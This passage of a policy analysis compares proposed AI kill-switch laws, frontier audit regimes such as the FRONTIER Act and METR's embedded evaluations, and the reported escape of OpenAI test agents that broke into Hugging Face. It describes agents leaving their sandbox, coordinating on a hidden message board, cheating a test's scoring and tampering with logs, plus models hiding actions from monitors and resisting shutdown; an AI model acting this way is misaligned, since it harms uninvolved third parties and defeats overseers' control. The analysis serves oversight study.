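But the bill does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption is reasonable when a faulty computer delays a report, but not when a broken off switch leaves a dangerous model running.

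### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), to fill the gap on AI shutdowns in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other members supported it, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

The amendment would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure.

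The proposal handled preparation and recovery better than the American bill did. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have had to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

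| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | A company that runs or sells access to the AI | Mainly data centre operators |
| When the government can act | After a covered incident | When it reasonably believes that an AI-related failure poses a catastrophic risk |
| Practice drills | Not required | Required |
| Restarting | No procedure | Incident report and preventive measures first |
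| Who reviews it | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | The High Court, at least for enforcement action |
| Penalty for disobedience | Up to $20 million a day | A criminal offence |

The amendment gave operators a right to apply to the High Court when the government closed premises or turned off systems because it suspected an offence. It gave them no similar right against the original shutdown order, although they could probably have challenged that order through ordinary judicial review.

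Shutting down a data centre could also disrupt unrelated services, since the building that runs a dangerous model may hold hospital records and payroll systems too. The amendment did not require the minister to consider that disruption.

MPs debated it on 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew its models. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the Fable 5 order as evidence that a foreign government's decision could derail British public services. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Commons voted on only three amendments that day and rejected all three. Sobel's was not one of them, and the bill passed without it.

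ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea in the House of Lords by proposing emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but said that Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other countries an effective kill switch. Boost's company would gain if the government bought from British suppliers, but the Fable 5 order supports his point.

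Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order organisations that run essential services to stop using a supplier's product if it threatened national security, even if the supplier was abroad. The minister would first have to consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. The organisation would get a reasonable period to carry out any steps the minister ordered.

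This approach suits a hospital better, because the order goes to the hospital itself and can allow it time to change suppliers. It is less useful against a model that is attacking someone, because the model would keep running for everyone else.

Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's duties for digital services cover AI models (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)). If they did, AI suppliers would have to manage risks to the systems behind their services, which could make an emergency shutdown less likely.

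### When hospitals and the grid depend on the model

Suppose 60 hospitals use one AI model to help decide which emergency patients to treat first, and a grid operator uses it to plan which power stations to run. The developer discovers that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring software, and nobody yet knows what those actions were. This is a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, and the secretary orders a full shutdown.

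The grid operator has kept its old forecasting program and switches to it within minutes. Some hospitals have experienced nurses who can take over, but others have cut staff and not practised working without the AI. Patients at those hospitals wait longer, and some may die.

The developer must notify users of the order "to the extent practicable", but the bill does not require notice before the model stops. A hospital that bought the AI through a scheduling company may not be on the developer's list of users. Only the developer can appeal, so a hospital cannot use an appeal to ask for more time to prepare.

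| | Fallback | Notice to hospitals and the grid operator | Compensation for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | CISA must only consider requiring one | From the developer, where practicable | None |
| Sobel's amendment | None required | None required | None, though the High Court could compensate a data centre operator |
| British government's amendments | None required, but time to carry out ordered steps | Direct, usually after consultation | None |
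| Fable 5 order | Anthropic's older models stayed online | Public statement on the day | None in Anthropic's announcements |

Moving the hospitals to an earlier version of the model would be quick, but it might not be safe. If the model learned during training to hide its actions, an earlier version might do the same, which would be a common-cause failure. An older version is a much better fallback if the danger comes from a new ability or a faulty update.

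Slowing the model down also works only with planning. If hospitals and grid operators send 2 percent of the model's requests and the developer cuts capacity to 10 percent of normal, it can still serve all of those requests. But if the developer treats every customer alike, about nine out of ten hospital requests fail while less urgent requests, such as help with emails, use up capacity. Grid operators usually try to spare hospitals when power is short, but none of the proposed texts requires AI developers to keep a list of customers to serve first.

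Suspending particular accounts could help when the danger comes from users. In a case like Fable 5's, a developer could cut off the general public and leave verified hospitals connected. This would be unsafe if the model itself were misbehaving, because it might do as much damage through a hospital's account as through any other.

Fallbacks also affect whether officials dare to use the power. Suppose that every hour the model stays on carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $30 billion disaster, and that shutting it down would cost its dependent users $100 million an hour. The expected loss from leaving it on is:

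$30 billion × 0.001 = $30 million an hour

On those figures, officials would leave the model running. If fallbacks prevented 90 percent of the disruption, a shutdown would cost only $10 million an hour, and officials should order it at once, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases. A country that wants a usable kill switch therefore has to pay for fallbacks in advance. Otherwise, turning off the most widely used models will cause too much disruption for officials to order it.

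The simplest improvement to either country's proposals would be to require operators of essential services to practise working without any AI they rely on. Developers should also have to warn those operators before a shutdown whenever a few minutes' delay would be safe. Compensation is a harder question, because paying hospitals from public funds might make officials reluctant to order a shutdown, but without compensation hospitals would bear the cost of a danger they did not create. A fair compromise would have the developer pay when its carelessness led to the order, and the government pay when the order proved unjustified.

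Foreign users have even less protection. The American bill directs CISA to consider the effects on critical infrastructure, which U.S. law defines by the country's own needs. A British hospital could lose access to the same model on the same evening without any official having considered the effect on its patients.

### Copies that an order cannot reach

A developer can turn off a model only on computers that it controls or that a cooperative company runs. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own services and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a shutdown has to reach all four. This is manageable only because a few companies hold all the authorised copies.

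If thieves have stolen a model's weights, ordering the developer to shut it down could cut off hospitals that use the model while the thieves keep running their copy. The same problem would arise if the model had copied itself to an outside server. Officials would then have to find the other copy, and it might be better to let the hospitals keep using the model while they looked.

Nobody can recall a model whose developer has published its weights, since anyone may have downloaded them. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions the problem only indirectly, by directing CISA, when it updates the bill's definitions, to consider how companies make weights available. Sobel's amendment would have gone slightly further, because a minister could have ordered a British data centre to stop running a copy, whoever made the model. But data centre operators may not know which models their customers run, and copies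 abroad would have been unaffected.

Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests. The switch should therefore work without the model's cooperation, for example by cutting power to the servers through equipment the model cannot reach over a network. Engineers use hard-wired pressure switches at pumping stations for the same reason. Neither the American bill nor Sobel's amendment explicitly requires that separation. The American bill does count a model subverting its own shutdown mechanism as a covered incident, but by then the switch may no longer work when the secretary orders someone to use it.

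## Independent audits: the FRONTIER Act and evaluators inside AI companies

A government that relies on an emergency shutdown needs someone to check beforehand that the shutdown works and that the developer would notice a reason to use it. American electricity companies have had compulsory outside cybersecurity audits for more than 15 years. No federal law requires anything similar of frontier developers, though a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms that the companies agreed to and could withdraw.

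### How auditors check the power grid

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At the time, American utilities followed reliability rules voluntarily. Congress made such rules mandatory in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose a nonprofit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write and enforce them.

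NERC's cybersecurity standards cover the bulk power system, which means large power stations, high-voltage lines and the control centres that run them. Many of the requirements are precise. For its more important systems, a utility must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and cut off a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours. An auditor can compare a list of the people who left last year with the access records and see who kept access for too long.

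Six regional bodies carry out most of the audits on NERC's behalf. They audit the organisations that operate the transmission network at least once every three years, and others at intervals based on risk. A utility cannot choose its auditor or negotiate the fee, because the money for audits comes from charges that electricity customers ultimately pay.

The law allows fines of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual penalties are usually far smaller. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty, then its largest for cybersecurity, for 127 violations at one company, 13 of which it rated as serious risks. The public notice didn't name the company, but journalists reported that it was Duke Energy. If they were right, the fine equaled about three and a half hours of Duke's revenue.

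The audits' benefits are hard to measure. Nobody has publicly blamed a large American blackout on a cyberattack, but that was also true before the standards existed. GAO found in 2019 that the standards did not fully reflect federal cybersecurity guidance, and that FERC had not properly considered a coordinated attack on many smaller sites. The standards also mostly leave out local distribution networks like Littleton's, where hackers stayed for ten months. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept notices of cybersecurity violations confidential, so outside researchers can't easily check whether utilities are improving.

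### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

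The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two checks, which ask different questions:

| | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | Large developers: over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Very large developers: over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
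| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's handling of risk good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |
| How often it produces a report | Every year | At least every six months |

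A very large developer would need both. The assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

The size limits leave out some companies that could be dangerous. Neither check would apply to a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had nothing to sell, or to a company that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, however capable its models were. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it, although better training methods are a reason to lower it.

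The bill protects infrastructure better than California's SB 53 in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. A gang's use of a model to build an attack on a water utility could therefore qualify, provided the attack could do as much harm as SB 53 requires. An ordinary outage at the developer would still not count, so auditors would not have to examine how it would affect hospitals.

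### When is a model safe enough to pass?

The licensed assessor would have to judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This is a weaker test than Learned Hand's. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion. A $5 million safeguard would halve that loss. Under Hand's test, the developer would be negligent to omit the safeguard, because it costs $5 million and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But the model would pass the bill's test without it, since the $50 billion in benefits exceeds the $10 billion expected loss. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger its developer could leave in place under the bill's test. A better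 test would require both that the benefits outweigh the risk and that the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost.

The bill leaves most of the detail to the assessors. An organisation applying for a licence would submit its own plan, setting out the benchmarks and methods it intended to use. The department would license it only if every part of the plan was adequate and the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Assessors could therefore hold licences for different methods. Because the developer would choose its assessor, it would have a reason to prefer the least demanding one, which would give assessors a reason to demand less.

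The bill contains some protection against this. A developer could not make the fee for its yearly audit depend on the result. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives assessors a good reason to write down every weakness they find. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so an assessor that was merely careless would not be liable to them.

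### What auditors could see and what the public would read

Both kinds of auditor would be entitled to access the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. For the yearly audit, a developer could require auditors to read documents on its premises and could forbid them to take notes or make copies. Any restrictions it placed on licensed assessors would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the assessors would have to disclose any important limits on their access in their report.

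Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer could reasonably remove trade secrets and security details. But it could also remove information to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are what the assessor is there to examine. A reader might learn that a safeguard had failed but not what it was supposed to do. Federal officials could request the unredacted assessment and review redactions that seemed too broad.

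### After a bad finding

If an assessor found that a developer monitored only half of its training runs and recommended monitoring all of them, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The assessor would have another week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessor's original report, the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the main findings, including that opinion.

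The July text does not require the developer to carry out the recommendation. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, refusing access or not responding, but not for an inadequate response. The maximum fine would be about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though a court could also order the company to comply.

If the assessor found an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

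These orders would have to explain the danger and state how the developer could get them lifted, which neither the Fable 5 letter nor the AI Kill Switch Act did. The bill would also stop the government from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could no longer use export controls in such a case.

The government would therefore have few options between publicity and a suspension. Poor monitoring, for example, is serious, but few assessors would call it an imminent catastrophe. By contrast, a NERC auditor who finds a late patch can start a process that ends in a fine and a compulsory plan to fix the problem.

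The new assessments would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the department would have until January 2028 to write the licensing rules. If it granted the first licence in April 2028, developers would have a year to hire an assessor, and the first report might not appear until October 2029.

### What would happen to state audit laws?

The federal bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. These areas overlap with most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would displace laws already in force. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California Governor Newsom signed two laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state systems for certifying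 independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A developer could argue that the federal bill would displace any duties those systems place on developers.

The ban extends to any "other requirement", which resembles the wording that barred the patient's claims in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. But the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims should survive.

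In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audits of frontier AI, praised the compromise bill's strong auditing provisions and said its preemption was narrower than the first draft's, but still wanted improvements. Others wanted the bill to cover dangerous tests more fully. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. He also wanted a committee vote in September.

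### Trahan's revisions of November 2026

On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would guarantee evaluators access, have the government assign evaluators to developers, allow corrective orders and make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

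Having the government assign assessors is the most valuable of these changes. It would bring the system closer to NERC's, in which utilities cannot look for a lenient auditor. Assessors could also criticise a developer without worrying about losing its next contract. But the Commerce Department, instead of the company, could then choose a weak assessor, and the president has called concern about AI safety a "hoax". Choosing assessors at random from those qualified, and rotating them between companies every few years, would reduce that danger.

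Corrective orders would give officials an option between publicity and suspension. In the monitoring example, officials could order the developer to monitor all its training runs by a certain date while its existing models stayed online. Hospitals and utilities would benefit too, because repairing a safeguard would disrupt them much less than shutting a model down.

In September, 20 organisations asked the Senate to make federal rules a floor that state laws can exceed. This may be the hardest change to pass, because it would leave Democrats little preemption to offer Republicans in a deal.

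### Three weeks for the National Security Agency

According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the Secure AI Act proposed by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The agency would receive the weights and the software needed to run the model. A board based at NIST would develop tests to decide which models the bill covers, so coverage would not depend on a computing threshold.

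The NSA would have no power to stop a release, and the developer could ignore the guidance it shared. The bill also sets no consequence if the tests take longer than 21 days and provides no way to settle a disagreement over the results. A developer that refused access could owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

Three weeks of testing by the NSA's professional hackers could still be very useful. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and the NSA might have found it sooner. But the agency would examine only the model, so it would not learn whether the developer monitors its training runs or listens to its safety staff. It also would not see any model that the developer kept for internal use. Moving the weights to a government agency would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

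A Republican objection also kept Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board off the Senate's fast track around the end of September. It was one of two AI safety bills that Republicans blocked this way that month. The fast track requires unanimous consent, so the objections don't show how many senators opposed the bills. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that the Senate did pass Warner's bill on cybersecurity in health care. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

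### What companies have agreed to without a law

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The order also provides for classified benchmarks. Secrecy makes sense for a test of hacking skills, because publishing the questions would help attackers and developers who wanted to train their models for the test, but it also means that a hospital choosing a supplier may never see the results.

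On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and with OpenAI's president. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, an independent external auditor, and a committee to review the auditor's findings.

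Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the committee would belong to the company's own board of directors. A good board would act on a bad report, but none of the accord's four steps requires it to tell the public or the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about 10 people might oversee it. Its text leaves open the possibility that the steps could become law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the White House that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

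Amodei had already gone further in a September essay calling for slower AI development, in which he promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but, as Lau and colleagues note, announced nothing similar.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

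Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full time inside large American banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority, because METR can only publish what it finds. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay matters because customers decide whether to adopt a new model in its first weeks, and by the time a warning is published three months later, the model may already have been replaced.

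| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | What the public learns | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC audit | Records, staff and sites | Very little since 2020 | Nothing that the standards cover |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Records, staff and systems they reasonably need | A summary and a redacted report | From the public: trade secrets, security details and risk-prevention mechanisms |
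| Secure AI Act | The weights and the software to run the model | The model's entry in a public register | Anything not needed to run the model |
| June executive order | Models that companies choose to submit | Little, as the benchmarks are classified | The whole model |
| September accord | Enough to assess internal controls | None of the four steps is publication | Whatever its contract with the auditor allows |
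| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | METR's reports | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | The assessors' reports | Confidential information, and it may ask for a delay |

Both companies' arrangements include METR. Few organisations have the skills for this work, and if the same one checks several developers with the same methods, a flaw in those methods could hide the same problem at all of them, which would be a common-cause failure in auditing.

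### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, METR published a review that was a demanding test of what an outside evaluator can establish. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (the models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed, as a best guess.

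METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Because its verdict depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities, METR's agreement in October is weak evidence about any stronger model released afterwards.

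The review also shows why access to unpublished material matters. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The same month, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

METR reached conclusions that were unwelcome to companies that had let its staff in, which is a good sign of independence. But the arrangement depended on the companies' permission, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to give it.

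### An auditor with few standards to check against

A NERC auditor can check whether a utility removed someone's access within the 24-hour limit. But there is no agreed limit on how often a frontier model may try to deceive its developer, and no agreement on how many tests a company must run to measure this.

The number of tests can decide the result. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of 500 attempts at a certain kind of task. The chance that an auditor sees it at least once in *n* tests is

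1 − (499/500)^n

With 100 tests the chance is about 18 percent, and with 1,000 it is about 86 percent. Two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one ran ten times as many tests. A hospital reading both reports might not notice the difference in the number of tests. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test as when it doesn't. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, running more of the same tests will not help.

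Standards could still cover much of the work. An auditor can already check who has access to the weights, whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covers every training run, how quickly it reported incidents, and whether the shutdown switch works in a drill. None of these checks requires a theory of the model's goals. With precise rules on these points, auditors would catch many ordinary failures, including some that METR found.

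Companies and auditors may concentrate too much on what they can count. Utilities have had that problem with NERC's standards, which reward good records as well as good security. A developer could meet every rule on access and logging and still release a model that nobody understands. The FRONTIER Act's assessments are meant to address this by having assessors decide whether a company's precautions are good enough, though they would have to rely largely on judgement until the science improves. They should state how confident they are and what they could not test, as METR did, instead of simply passing or failing a developer.

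Even so, an outsider's judgement is more useful than a company's assessment of itself. Under the EU's AI Act, companies assess their own infrastructure AI before selling it. They face the same shortage of standards as outside auditors and have a much stronger incentive to pass their own systems.

### Should the industry write its own standards?

Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to King & Spalding, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them. FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a federal agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and inspects and fines them.

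The companies have a reasonable case. Their staff know more about frontier models than most officials do, and a private body can change a technical standard faster than Congress can amend a law. Grid regulation also lends their case some support. Utilities help draft NERC's standards and vote on them, and FERC decides whether to approve them. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a subject the industry would prefer to avoid.

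But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and NERC well over 1,000 organisations, so no single member can easily control the rules. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so two or three of them could block a standard, or write one that suited their own methods and kept out new competitors. Cooperation among so few rivals also carries legal risks. In September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

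Both problems are reasons to give such a body a statute and a government supervisor from the start. The industry set up NERC as a voluntary organisation in 1968, after an earlier blackout, and utilities could ignore its rules for 37 years. An AI law could avoid that delay by letting the industry propose standards within a year and directing NIST to write any that were missing or too weak. The Commerce Department would then assign auditors to check them.

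## Who answers for the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, and regulators in Washington and Brussels are asking questions. By early December no court had decided whether the company was at fault. Incident-reporting laws would have done little to prevent the attack, because OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible.

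### The test and the damage

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got out through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, then entered Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally published.

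In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test, which the models inferred Hugging Face might hold. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Those who joined seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to find its solutions. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, wrote that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. If the investigators are right, better protection for the answers would not have solved the problem.

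According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that they accessed five customer datasets. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models people download from it. Altering those models could have spread the damage much further.

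OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its services. The incident harmed Hugging Face, its customers and the owners of the other accounts, none of whom had agreed to take part in the test.

### When each company knew

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in other training runs reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
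| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package software | OpenAI, which told the software's maker the next day |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which noticed an intrusion that week or just after |
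| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own computers | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials, and OpenAI confirmed the likely link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face could not tell which model the attacker had used.

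Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that safeguards in leading commercial models blocked parts of the work that involved analysing malicious software. The company used GLM, an openly available model, instead. A hospital or utility that plans to rely on AI during a cyberattack should find out beforehand whether its model will do this kind of analysis.

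California and OpenAI disagree about how the company found out. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first received an alert from its own systems on 19 July, then searched and found Hugging Face credentials. The second version makes OpenAI look only slightly more careful, because the alert came six days after the break-in ended and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own computers.

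### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They said that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the June alert, the 5 July discovery and the decision to restart the tests. The investigators' report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little information about what OpenAI's managers knew, which matters more in deciding whether the company was careless.

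One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, can demand evidence. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, though some of the facts its investigators collect can be used. A similar body for AI could reduce the fear that investigating an accident will only help a future plaintiff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR made a less formal proposal, asking companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

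### California's lawsuit

State officials began to act within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. In early August, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the attack, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. California opened its own investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

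The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about the safety of its tests, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the attorney general's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure at risk.

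Neither claim is for negligence, but the complaint describes something very like a duty of care to strangers. It argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.

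Whether OpenAI ignored warning signs or missed them could matter in court. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes knowing it was dangerous. The state accuses OpenAI of acting knowingly too. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. If a judge believes that, the state may find it easier to prove carelessness than knowledge.

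The state will probably have more success with a claim of deception. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI misled anyone, since some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. Outsiders can't tell whether they were because, according to the attorney general, OpenAI refused to give details.

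### What the state could win

The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be:

80 × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

That would hardly matter to OpenAI. But the court could instead count each misleading statement as a violation, and there may be a great many. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

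The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to give up any profits from the violations. The prototype never went on sale, so the state would have to connect those profits to products that customers bought because of OpenAI's safety promises. Any refunds would go to those customers, and Hugging Face would get nothing.

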